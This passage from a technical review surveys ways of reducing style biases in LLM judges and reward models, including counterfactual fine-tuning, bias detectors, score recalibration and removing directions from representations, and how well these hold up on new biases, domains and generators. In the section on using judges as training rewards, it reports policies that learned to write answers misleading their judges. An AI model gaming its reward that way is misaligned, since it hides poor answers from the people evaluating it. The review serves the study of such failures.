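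| RRM | Neither | Ties under unrelated queries | Relevant answers beat irrelevant ones |
| Paraphrase training | Neither | Equal scores for paraphrases | Ordinary preference pairs |

When developers name the cue, they know what to measure when testing the result, but the training pairs target only that cue. Naming quality attributes can cover cues that nobody has thought of, but it takes many model calls and relies on the model that names the attributes. RRM requires naming neither cues nor attributes, and it takes the fewest resources to build. On the Gemma judges above, it gained 1.3 points over plain training as a pairwise judge and 4.3 as a reward model, so it is a sensible baseline for the methods that need more resources.

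Even the designs that name no cue adopt the zero-effect target when they use ties, because a tie label teaches the judge to disregard a difference even where people have a real preference. A developer who wanted to match people could replace the even split in the tie loss with the share *q* of people who prefer one version:

$$L_q = -q\ln\sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\ln\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The loss is then lowest when that version leads by ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). For structure, which about 90% of people preferred in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, the lead would be 2.2 points. For jargon, which 20.9% preferred, the version with more jargon would trail by 1.3 points. This approach requires human votes for each cue, and probably for each kind of query, whereas RRM and paraphrase training are meant to work without that information.

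## Whether the repair holds for new biases, domains and text generators

Kim and colleagues trained their judge to resist only length bias, while Crome and RRM are meant to cover cues that nobody has identified. To find out how well such a repair generalizes, a developer needs test data that differ from the training data in a known way, and four such differences matter in practice.

| What is new | Example of a test |
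|---|---|
| The bias | Train the judge against jargon, then measure its preference for lists |
| The domain | Train it against length in everyday chat, then measure its preference for length in medicine or law |
| The generator | Use one model's answers and rewrites for the training pairs and another's for the test pairs |
| The use | Train a policy with the judge's scores, then check the policy's answers by independent means |

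The first three tests measure the repair by subtracting the debiased judge's bias from that of a control judge trained without the debiasing data. Suppose the control has a skew of 80% for jargon and 70% for lists, and training against jargon lowers these to 50% and 64%. The repair is 30 points for jargon and 6 for lists, so a fifth of it carried over to lists. As in the tests for overcorrection, the cue must appear in the better answer in some of the pairs.

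### New biases

Most of the fine-tuning studies test a judge on the biases it was trained on. For their single-cue runs, Bharadwaj and colleagues report results only on the cue used in training, though testing all five cues each time would have taken little extra work.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, come closer to a test on new biases. They trained a model to describe in words what a reward model responds to. To check a description, another model adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The description passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. From 50 pairs of answers scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, the researchers identified six suspected biases: padding, polished language, restating the user's situation, adding side topics, assertive wording, and precise-looking estimates of uncertainty.

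The researchers then used GPT-4o to write such behaviours into the rejected answers of Skywork pairs, and fine-tuned three open reward models on the result. For each model, they also trained a control on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives accuracy for the original model, the control and the debiased model, in that order. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to misleading answers, and JudgeBench tests how well the models judge content.

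| Reward model | JudgeBiasBench | RewardHackBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 62.6%, 65.1%, 70.4% | 70.2%, 74.8%, 77.8% | 58.6%, 59.4%, 60.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 69.0%, 70.1%, 74.5% | 70.2%, 76.2%, 78.7% | 63.5%, 61.6%, 62.2% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 75.8%, 76.4%, 76.6% | 76.9%, 77.6%, 78.0% | 70.7%, 71.5%, 70.3% |

The controls also improved on RewardHackBench, so more than half of the improvement came from extra training of any kind. The debiasing data added 3.1 and 2.5 points for the first two models and 0.4 for the Skywork model, which started out much stronger.

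The main results don't separate biases that resemble the six training biases from biases that don't, but RewardHackBench's five categories allow a rough check. For the first two models, the debiased version beat the control by 4.3 and 5.0 points on broken reasoning, 6.2 and 6.2 on sycophancy, and 3.5 and 4.9 on off-topic answers. On style, it was 1.0 and 0.5 points worse than the control. On surface features, it was 2.5 points better for the first model and 3.0 points worse for the second. The six training biases mostly concern style and surface features, so nearly all of the added benefit was outside the categories closest to them.

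The gains could be transfer to new biases, although two of the six training biases (restating the user's feelings and adding side topics) are close to sycophancy and off-topic answers. Broken reasoning is the most clearly new category. But judging by the percentages, each category has only 140 to 226 test items, and the 6.2-point gain on sycophancy is 13 more correct verdicts out of 210, which is within the sampling error. The gains on JudgeBiasBench are larger, but a general penalty on polish could also produce them.

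### A bias detector on biases it had not seen

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) test new biases more directly in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*. They left the judge unchanged and fine-tuned a second model, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector (RBD), to check the judge's verdicts. The detector reads the question, the answers and the verdict, then writes an analysis that ends with a yes or no on whether the verdict is biased. If the answer is yes, the judge reads the analysis and decides again. The two models can repeat this until the detector finds no bias or they reach a set number of rounds.

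Yang and colleagues trained the detector on four biases:

- For *verbosity*, they cut the correct solution to a school mathematics problem down to its final number and left the wrong solution at full length.
- For *position*, they swapped the order of the answers.
- For *bandwagon*, they added a false statement that 90% of people preferred the worse answer.
- For *sentiment*, GPT-4o gave the correct option a sad or frustrated tone and the wrong options a cheerful one.

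As in BSR, a verdict counted as biased if it was right before the change and wrong after it. A larger reasoning model wrote an analysis of each verdict, and Yang and colleagues kept only the analyses that ended with the correct label. They then fine-tuned detectors of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the remaining examples, about 1,670 in total.

Using the 8-billion-parameter detector with eight judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised their average accuracy by 37.2 percentage points for verbosity bias, 9.9 for bandwagon bias and 8.5 for sentiment bias. For position bias, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose by 7.2 points.

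On verbosity bias, the detector's help raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 20.2% to 92.0% on pairs where the correct answer was a bare number, but the model judged both versions of a pair correctly in only 44.0% of cases. In another 48%, it chose the correct answer when that answer was a bare number and rejected it when it included the working. The detector may have solved the problem itself and passed the result to the judge. It may also have learned that the short answer is correct, since that was true of every verbosity pair in training. Yang and colleagues saw this shortcut when they trained a detector on yes-or-no labels alone, and they introduced the written analyses partly to prevent it.

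In October 2026, Yin and colleagues tried the detector with three newer judges. They used their own tests of invented authority, confident tone and professional formatting, none of which the detector had been trained on. For comparison, they also had each judge criticise its first verdict and then decide again, with no extra training.

| Bias | Judge | Alone | With the detector | With self-critique |
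|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| Authority | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 77.6% | 82.4% |
| Authority | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 61.8% | 65.6% |
| Confidence | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Confidence | gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 91.4% | 96.2% |
| Confidence | Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 91.6% | 96.2% |
| Formatting | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 95.0% | 98.4% |
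| Formatting | gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 94.0% | 97.2% |
| Formatting | Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 88.6% | 95.6% |

The detector lowered accuracy in five of the nine cases, while self-critique raised it in all nine. Yin and colleagues conclude that the detector does not generalise reliably. Their table supports this, although the detector raised accuracy by 1.2 points on average. All of the gains were on authority bias, possibly because an invented citation resembles the invented majority in the bandwagon training data.

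The five drops are small, between 1.0 and 2.6 points, or 5 to 13 verdicts out of 500. The two on confidence could easily be chance. All three judges got worse on formatting, with a combined loss of 32 verdicts out of 1,500, which is harder to attribute to chance.

New biases may not be the only cause. The detector was trained on position bias, one of its four training biases, but it lowered consistency on that bias for all three newer judges, by 5.4, 3.8 and 23.3 points. It had raised consistency for all eight older judges, though the two studies define consistency slightly differently. The drop may be partly because the detector learned from the mistakes of earlier judges and newer judges make different ones.

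Self-critique also had an advantage because the prompt named the bias to look for. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 only whether "any systematic bias" had influenced its verdict, the gain on authority fell from 5.6 points to 2.0, slightly below the detector's 2.4. On formatting, accuracy with this general prompt was 97.4%, about the same as without critique.

Counterfactual fine-tuning could transfer better or worse than the detector did, because it changes how the judge weighs the answers in the first place. An external critic can only prompt the judge to reconsider its verdict, and it does harm when it wrongly flags a correct one.

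### New domains

A new subject can cause two separate problems for a debiased judge: it may assess content less well, and its correction for style may be too weak or too strong. The second problem appears in the reward models that penalised long mathematics solutions, although they generally scored longer answers higher.

Early evidence on how well fine-tuned judges handle unfamiliar tests was discouraging. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four open judges with 7 to 13 billion parameters, all fine-tuned without special debiasing data. Each came close to GPT-4 or beat it on its own test set. On other test sets, a new task format lowered scores more than new questions did. Prometheus-13B, which was trained to grade one answer at a time, scored 45% on a set of human-labelled comparisons, against 69% for PandaLM, the judge built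 for that set, and 76% for GPT-4. JudgeLM and Auto-J, which were trained to compare pairs on other data, scored 68% and 72%, about as well as PandaLM.

The four judges did worst on the parts of LLMBar where the wrong answer is more polished. They were right 17% to 47% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 64% to 77% for GPT-4. Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turns a general language model into a "task-specific classifier". To support this, they trained three new judges on the same data. One generated its verdicts as text, one used a classification layer, and one was based on DeBERTa, an older kind of model that does not generate text. The three matched one another's verdicts far more closely (F1 scores of about 83 to 85) than they matched GPT-4's (about 65). Because DeBERTa learned nearly the same verdicts with little general ability, the fine-tuned judges probably weren't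 using much of their own general ability.

Later work suggests that the training method matters. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the HelpSteer2 preference dataset and tested it on RewardBench. When the judge learned to give only a verdict, its accuracy fell from 68.8% to 54.6%. When it learned to reason first, through a short imitation stage followed by further optimisation on the correctness of its verdicts, accuracy rose to 84.1%. Verdict-only training doesn't always do damage, since it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 77.4% to 83.5%. The paper also tested an 8-billion-parameter judge trained with OffsetBias, which scored 66.0% on RM-Bench and 68.7% on the test set built for Auto-J, close to GPT-4o's 68.8% and 69.8%. There was no matched control for this judge, so its scores don't show how well the debiasing itself transferred.

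*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) covers a related task, checking translations of ordinary language into formal logic. It measures verifiers by AUROC, the chance that a verifier scores a random correct item above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing. A reward model that scored finished translations reached 0.76 on data like its training set but only 0.51 to 0.58 on six unfamiliar datasets. The study's own generative verifier reached 0.96 on familiar data and between 0.64 and 0.96 on the unfamiliar datasets. Transfer therefore depended heavily on both the verifier and the dataset, and testing on a single unfamiliar dataset would have been misleading.

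A judge can be less accurate even on new questions of a familiar kind. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer to problems in competition mathematics and in 14 academic and professional fields. Nearly all the judges were less accurate on unseen questions than on new answers to questions from their training data. A judge may have memorized which answers were right for the questions it was trained on. Content benchmarks that share questions with the training data would therefore overstate how much accuracy a debiased judge retains.

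Yang and colleagues ran one direct test of whether the bias correction carries over to a new domain, and found that it did, but much less strongly. They tried their detector, which had learned about verbosity only from mathematics problems, on factual questions with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. The judge's accuracy rose from 71.2% to 79.6% with the 8-billion-parameter detector and to 88.2% with the 14-billion-parameter one. In mathematics, the smaller detector had raised the same judge's accuracy from 22.6% to 87.0%. It removed a net 83% of the judge's errors in mathematics, compared with 29% on factual questions.

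### Why the variety of edits matters

The same difficulty arose in text classification before anyone applied counterfactual data to LLM judges. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked people to edit documents just enough to reverse their labels, such as by turning a positive film review into a negative one. Classifiers trained on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones, and vice versa. Classifiers trained on both sets did well on both and relied less on irrelevant features such as the film's genre.

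Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why such gains often don't carry over to new datasets. The features that people edit do indicate the label, but so do others that they leave unchanged. If editors usually reverse a review by swapping "brilliant" for "dull", a classifier can fit the edited pairs from adjectives alone and may neglect other good evidence, such as a description of people leaving the cinema early. Joshi and He also found that the edits can strengthen existing spurious patterns. They conclude that a lack of variety in the edits limits how well the method generalises.

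The content pairs used for judges carry the same risk. If a rewriting model always lowers accuracy by changing a date or a name, the judge may get better at spotting those errors but not at noticing an omitted warning. Style edits can be just as narrow, so a judge trained not to favour bulleted lists may still favour tables, and one trained not to favour Latinate medical terms may still favour Latinate legal terms. Crome's separate attributes for each query should help with content, but the edits for each attribute can still be repetitive even when the attributes are varied.

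None of the fine-tuning experiments discussed so far trains a judge against a cue in one domain and then measures the effect of the same cue in another, with a matched control. A developer could add this test with few changes to the method by sorting the queries by subject before rewriting them, leaving one subject out of training, and comparing skew and accuracy on that subject with the results on the rest.

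### New generators

Developers release new language models every few weeks, so a judge soon has to score answers from models that did not exist when it was trained. These answers may differ from those it was trained on in style, in quality and in how strongly the two are correlated.

Reward models do respond to whose writing an answer resembles. Fein and colleagues measured this with 4,800 answers written by 24 language models. For each answer *y* to a query *x*, they calculated *s*ₘ, the average log-probability per byte that model *m* gives to the text, and compared it with the other models' values:

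$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \underset{p \neq m}{\text{median}}\; s_p(y \mid x)$$

A high Δ*s*ₘ means the answer is more typical of model *m* than of the others. They calculated Δ*s*ₘ for ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and correlated it with the scores from five reward models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute size, which is weak, but every reward model had some correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with particular language models. On this measure, resemblance to one model's writing accounts for about 1% of the variation in the ranking of scores on average, and 4% to 16% in the strongest cases.

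A correlation between a judge's scores and how closely a text resembles one model's writing doesn't by itself prove a bias. If that model tends to write better answers, a perfect judge would also give higher scores to text that resembles its writing. Fein and colleagues consider the signal too closely tied to content for a simple correction to remove.

Other studies link such preferences to ties between the judge and the model it judges. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts, and found that reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or its family, slightly higher than other reward models did. Reward models trained on preference data from Tulu, a family of open models, also favoured Tulu's answers more than reward models trained on the Skywork data did. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges favour models trained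 on text from the judge itself or from a related model.

The main worry with counterfactual fine-tuning is still that the judge learns to mark down the writing habits of the model that wrote the edits. If that model was GPT-4o, a simple check would be to have it paraphrase some answers without adding any bias cue. If the debiased judge scores these paraphrases lower than the originals, and the control judge doesn't, the training has probably taught the debiased judge to recognise GPT-4o's writing.

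*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) includes a control of this kind for a benchmark. Its developers had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reword every answer while keeping the meaning, then tested whether reward models still preferred the same ones. They also trained simple classifiers to pick the better answer from style alone. These reached at most 65% accuracy, which rules out a strong stylistic cue but is still above the 50% expected from guessing. Both checks would also be useful for debiasing data.

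In some existing studies, one model wrote the training text and another wrote the test edits, although the researchers didn't design the studies to test transfer between models. Zhou and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's answers but tested on Gemini's edits, so the large drop in BSR can't come entirely from recognising GPT-4o. RewardExplainer's gains on JudgeBiasBench also came with this change of model between training and testing. But in both cases a language model still wrote the test edits, and habits that most such models share could have helped the judge.

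A change in the models that write the answers is a different matter, and Singh and colleagues tested it with ordinary fine-tuned judges. They divided nine open models into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved 17% to 26% of the competition mathematics problems, and a stronger, mostly newer group, which solved 42% to 50%. Both answers in a pair came from the same model. They then trained judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters on one group's answers and tested them on both. Two of their measures are

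$$\text{FutureProof} = A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - A_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

$$\text{RefreshAdvantage} = A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - A_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

where *J* is a judge trained on answers from the group in its subscript, and *A* is its accuracy on answers from the group in the other subscript.

On the mathematics problems, judges trained on the weaker models' answers always did worse on the stronger models' answers, so FutureProof was negative for every judge and training method. This may only mean that stronger models' errors are harder to spot. RefreshAdvantage avoids that problem by comparing two judges on the same answers. It was always positive, and retraining on the stronger models' answers gained up to 7.6 points. The retrained judges also did as well, or nearly as well, on the weaker models' answers as judges trained on the weaker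 models' answers. For two of the three models Singh and colleagues tried, continuing to train an existing judge on the stronger models' answers brought most of the same benefit.

Debiased judges probably become outdated in a similar way, and the correction for style could become outdated sooner than the ability to judge content. For example, new models may use lists more selectively. A list would then be a better sign of quality than it was in the training data, and the old correction would be too strong. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) tested reward models on data where sycophancy played a different role than in training. An ordinary model's accuracy fell to 47% in the worst case, about the same as random scores, while a version built to separate the bias from the model's other features stayed within 0.05 of a model trained on unbiased data. The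 result is promising, but the reward model was a small network on top of BERT, a 2018 language model, and the researchers had injected the bias themselves.

### Use as a training reward

Training a policy on the judge's scores changes the text the judge has to score, because the policy learns to write more of whatever scores highly. Any style the judge still overrates becomes more common, including styles too rare to appear in a test set.

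Best-of-*N* selection, which Srivastava and colleagues used with up to 32 candidates to test Crome, applies much less of this pressure. If the policy initially writes a certain kind of misleading answer once in every 10,000 attempts, a set of 32 candidates has about a 0.3% chance of including one. A training run that samples a million answers would produce about 100 of them even if the rate stayed the same, and each high score makes the next such answer more likely. Srivastava and colleagues also trained a policy on a fixed set of answers that the judge had labelled, so the judge did not score any new answers from the policy during training.

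*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary judges both on a fixed test set and as training rewards. It treated a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of correctness and used its ratings to fine-tune smaller judges, some of which reasoned before scoring. After fine-tuning, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with the large model about equally well on the test set, but they had very different effects as training rewards. As policies trained with the non-reasoning judges, their scores from those judges rose while the large model's ratings of their answers fell.

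Policies trained with the reasoning judges earned high ratings from the large model, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to write ones that misled the judges. These answers also misled a different judge on a public benchmark. So a judge's score on a fixed test was a poor guide to its effect in training, and a stronger judge could not be relied on to check the result.

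Those judges had not been debiased with counterfactual data. Among the debiased judges described earlier, Kim and colleagues' came closest to this test. Policies trained with them wrote answers about half as long as before, a change that accuracy on fixed pairs had not predicted. A fuller test would train several policies with the debiased judge and several with its control, using the same prompts and number of steps. It would then compare the policies' use of the cue the developer had targeted, their use of other cues that might replace it, and the correctness of their answers. Because a policy can learn to mislead more than one judge, correctness should be measured on problems with verifiable solutions, or by people who read the answers without knowing which judge trained the policy.

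## Corrections that leave the judge's weights unchanged

Counterfactual fine-tuning is worth its drawbacks only if it works better than simpler corrections that leave the judge's weights unchanged. A developer can instead change the prompt, ask the judge more than once, adjust the scores afterwards, or edit the internal representation from which the judge computes a score.

### Prompts and repeated judgments

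Soumik compared nine strategies for generative judges, using five models, 400 pairs with human votes from MT-Bench and 200 adversarial pairs from LLMBar. Four of the strategies matter most here:

- *Order swap*: the judge sees the pair in both orders, and the verdict is a tie if the two calls disagree.
- *Rubric*: the judge scores five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, before giving a verdict.
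- *Reasoning*: the judge has to analyse the answers step by step first.
- *Combined*: the judge gets the rubric and the reasoning instruction in one prompt, in both orders.

The rubric alone changed agreement on MT-Bench by at most about 2 points. The table gives agreement with the human labels for the other three strategies.

| Judge | MT-Bench: plain prompt | Order swap | Reasoning | Combined | LLMBar: plain prompt | Order swap | Reasoning | Combined |
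|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

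Five gains on MT-Bench were significant when tested individually: the combined strategy for Claude, Flash and Llama, reasoning for Claude, and the order swap for Flash. Soumik gives conflicting counts of how many remain significant after correcting for 20 comparisons. Three do by the p-values from his regression (the combined strategy for Claude and Flash, and reasoning for Claude), but only the two combined-strategy gains do by his simpler paired test.

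The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points without making it less biased. Claude's preference for markdown rose from +0.68 to +0.73 on Soumik's scale, and its preference for padded answers went from −0.12 to +0.14. Four of the five judges favoured padding more under the combined strategy than under the plain prompt. Reasoning alone reduced the preference for markdown more consistently, from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it did not lower any judge's agreement on either benchmark.

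Swapping the order of the answers can't cancel a style preference, because the style moves with the answer. The benefit of swapping on MT-Bench comes partly from ties. People called 24% of those pairs ties, while Flash called only 4% ties with the plain prompt and 16% with the combined strategy, so some of Flash's extra ties probably matched the human ones.

On LLMBar one answer is always better, so every tie counts as an error. The order swap significantly lowered accuracy on it for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama, by 6.5 to 11.1 points. When a judge's verdict depends on the order of the answers, a single call is right about half the time, but the swap turns the verdict into a tie, which counts as wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 7.5-point loss is consistent with about 15% of its verdicts changing with the order. A developer who needs a winner could break ties at random and recover most of the loss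 on average.

Soumik ran these experiments in 2025, and newer judges may respond differently. Yin and colleagues tried self-critique prompts on 2026 models and found that the prompts helped most when they named the bias.

### Subtracting a fitted curve

Reward models don't follow instructions about how to judge, but a developer can correct their scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat a score as the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on one measurable feature, such as length. They plot the scores of many answers against length and fit a curve by locally weighted regression, which fits a line around each length and gives the nearest answers the most weight. If *r̂* is the height of the curve and |*A*| the length of answer *A*, the corrected difference between two answers is

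$$\hat\Delta = \big[r(q,A) - r(q,B)\big] - \big[\hat r(|A|) - \hat r(|B|)\big]$$

Suppose a long answer scores 2.6 and a short one 2.0, while the curve predicts 2.1 and 1.2 for answers of those lengths. The long answer's lead of 0.6 is smaller than the predicted 0.9, so the short answer wins by 0.3 after the correction.

This correction needs no human labels, and Huang and colleagues corrected 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on a single processor. Across 33 reward models, the average RewardBench score rose by 3.11 points, with larger gains for the more biased models. The researchers fitted each curve to the benchmark's own answers, so a developer with a different mix of answers would have to fit a new one.

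A curve can also follow a bias that changes with length, unlike the usual fixed penalty per word. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that scores rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly. A fixed penalty that suited short answers would therefore lower the scores of long ones too much.

Zhao and colleagues retrained the reward model until its scores no longer followed their curve, instead of subtracting the curve. Their method therefore changes the weights, but it has the same trade-off. With Gemma-2-9B, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 69.1% on pairs where people preferred the longer answer and rose from 47.6% to 66.4% where they preferred the shorter one. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 66.4% to 67.3%. They argue that the first drop reflects the loss of a shortcut. That probably explains most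 of the drop, but these figures don't show how much came from losing the shortcut and how much from losing real credit for useful detail.

The subtraction has the same problem because it assumes that answers of every length are equally good on average. If longer answers tend to be more complete, the curve includes some of that difference in quality, and subtracting the curve removes it from the scores.

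A correction fitted to all queries together can also fail within a single query. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to an easy question, 100 and 200 words long, at 3.0 and 3.2. It scores two answers to a hard question, 500 and 600 words long, at 1.0 and 1.2. Within each question, the longer answer leads by 0.2. But a straight line fitted to all four points falls by 0.46 for every 100 words, because the hard question has longer answers and lower scores. Subtracting that line would increase the longer answer's lead to about 0.66. A local curve would handle this example better, but in real data easy and hard questions have answers of overlapping lengths.

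Best-of-*N* selection and policy training both compare answers to the same query, so length bias within a prompt matters for both. Fein and colleagues had five reward models choose among 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts. Their own method, which edits the representation, left a weaker correlation between length and score within each prompt than Huang and colleagues' global correction did, and the chosen answers had a higher length-adjusted win rate.

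### Recalibrating the judge's confidence

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects the probability that a generative judge states for its verdict, using human preferences as the standard. Let *f*(*X*) be the judge's probability that people prefer the first answer in pair *X*, and let *Y* be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. For a group of pairs *g*, such as those where the first answer is longer, the bias is the largest average error within any range of confidence *I*:

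$$\text{bias}_g(f) = \max_{I}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[Y - f(X) \,\big|\, g(X)=1,\ f(X)\in I\big]\Big|$$

If the judge gives long first answers a 60% chance of winning and people choose them only 45% of the time, the bias is 15 percentage points. Lowering the judge's probability to 45% removes the bias and reverses the verdict. This correction uses the human-effect target, so the corrected judge would still favour longer answers to whatever extent people do.

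CallM corrects the judge's probabilities without a predefined list of groups. A language model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style. An algorithm called MCGrad then uses the differences between the two answers' embeddings to find groups of pairs where the judge's probabilities are systematically wrong, and adjusts those probabilities.

The researchers tested CallM on five datasets with the open model Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge. It reduced calibration error by a median of about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for favouring the judge's own model family. The best of the other methods, most of which target answer order, reached 36%, 22% and 31%. Labelling a known bias still helps. When CallM also received labels for the length groups, its error on length fell by another 32% on average.

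Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 points over the uncorrected judge. But CallM learned from four fifths of each dataset and was tested on the rest, so it could have learned preferences specific to that dataset. On RewardBench, where it reached 93%, different writers produced the better and worse answers, and the embeddings may also reveal who wrote each one. The gains are therefore weak evidence that the corrected judge assesses content better. Testing it on a dataset from another source would be more informative. CallM also needs many labels. The remaining position error was 2.8% on the largest dataset (73,900 pairs) and 13.4% on MT-Bench (709 pairs).

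A different kind of score correction limits the effect of a bias without trying to remove it. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) measure how far a judge's scores move when an answer is reformatted, then shrink all the scores towards a central value and add random noise. This guarantees that a similar change will rarely move the scores by more than a chosen amount. The corrected scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. But shrinking reduces score differences due to content as much as those due to style, and it doesn't change which answer scores higher, so the judge's preference for a style remains.

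### Removing a direction from the representation

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model one step before it produces a score. At that point the model represents the query and answer as a vector **h**, a long list of numbers. They collect vectors for examples with the cue and without it, such as long and concise correct solutions to the same mathematics problem. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction **p** associated with the cue. They then remove each new answer's component along that direction:

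$$\mathbf{p} = \frac{\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-}}{\lVert \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{+} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{-} \rVert}, \qquad \mathbf{h}_{\text{null}} = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

**p**ᵀ**h** measures how strongly the direction is present in an answer, and α sets the fraction to remove. If the final layer is linear with weights **w**, the score changes by −α(**p**ᵀ**h**)(**w**ᵀ**p**). Suppose **p**ᵀ**h** is 3 for a long answer and 1 for a short one, and **w**ᵀ**p** is −0.4. The direction then lowers the long answer's score by 1.2 and the short one's by 0.4, and removing it fully (α = 1) cancels the long answer's 0.8-point relative penalty. The same formula would cancel a bonus, so the developer doesn't need to know whether the cue raises or lowers scores.

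The four newer reward models penalised long mathematics solutions, and their average gap in accuracy between concise and long correct solutions fell from 14.6 points to 4.5. The old DeBERTa model had favoured length. Removing that bias lowered its accuracy on long correct solutions from 83.7% to 46.6%, which is about the same as on concise ones and no better than guessing.

The reward models also penalized hedging. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, and removing the hedging direction brought the penalty close to zero. But a correct answer is better stated directly than hedged, and the correction also removed part of the models' preference for direct answers. Before the correction, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B preferred the direct version 100% of the time on school mathematics questions. Afterward, it did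 so 59.9% of the time on questions it had originally ranked correctly and 50.8% on those it had ranked wrongly. The correction therefore made the preference depend slightly on whether the model had ranked the question correctly.

How much to remove depends on the model. In a related test, answers ended with a statement of low, medium or high confidence, and the researchers measured how well the confidence each model favoured correlated with its accuracy. Removing the whole direction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based Skywork model. Removing half left the Llama model's correlation unchanged.

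Removing the length direction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 across all five models from 70.1% to 69.3%, while removing the hedging direction left it unchanged. Fein and colleagues showed statistically that the loss was smaller than 5 points, but that is a generous limit for a repair meant to preserve judgment of content. The average also includes DeBERTa, whose accuracy had little room to fall because it was 26.4%, little better than guessing. Removing the length direction lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy by 1.9 points.

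The AllenAI model also shows the problem with applying one correction in every domain. Removing a length direction found in mathematics raised the correlation between the model's scores and answer length on RewardBench 2 from 0.37 to 0.44. Fein and colleagues regard this as undoing an excessive length penalty. But long wrong answers easily swayed the same model on JudgeBiasBench, so the correction could make that bias worse.

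The method worked poorly on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues added the user's own guess to each question and removed the direction for agreeing with it. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B on the BigBench questions, agreement with wrong guesses fell from 36.5% to 16.0% on questions the model got right without the guess. But agreement with correct guesses also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%, on questions it got wrong without the guess. For the AllenAI model on mathematics, agreement with wrong guesses rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. The models seem to represent deference to the user and useful information from the user along much the same direction. Fein and colleagues expect a single correction to work poorly on a preference for one language model's writing style too, because that preference comes from many features that vary with the prompt.

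### Choosing between them

The main practical differences are the access a correction requires and the information a developer has to supply.

| Correction | Access to the judge | Extra cost per judgment | Must the bias be named? | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning prompt | Prompts | Longer output | No | None |
| Order swap | Prompts | A second call | Yes (position) | None |
| Fitted curve | Scores | Almost none | Yes | Many scored answers |
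| CallM | Stated probabilities | Embedding both answers | No, but it helps | Human preferences |
| Removing a direction | Internal activations | Almost none | Yes | Contrasting examples |
| Counterfactual fine-tuning | Weights | None | Depends on the design | Thousands of training pairs |

For a commercial judge available only through an interface, a developer can change the prompt or use CallM. For a reward model with open weights, the developer can apply the fitted curve or remove a direction, and both take little enough compute to try before any fine-tuning.

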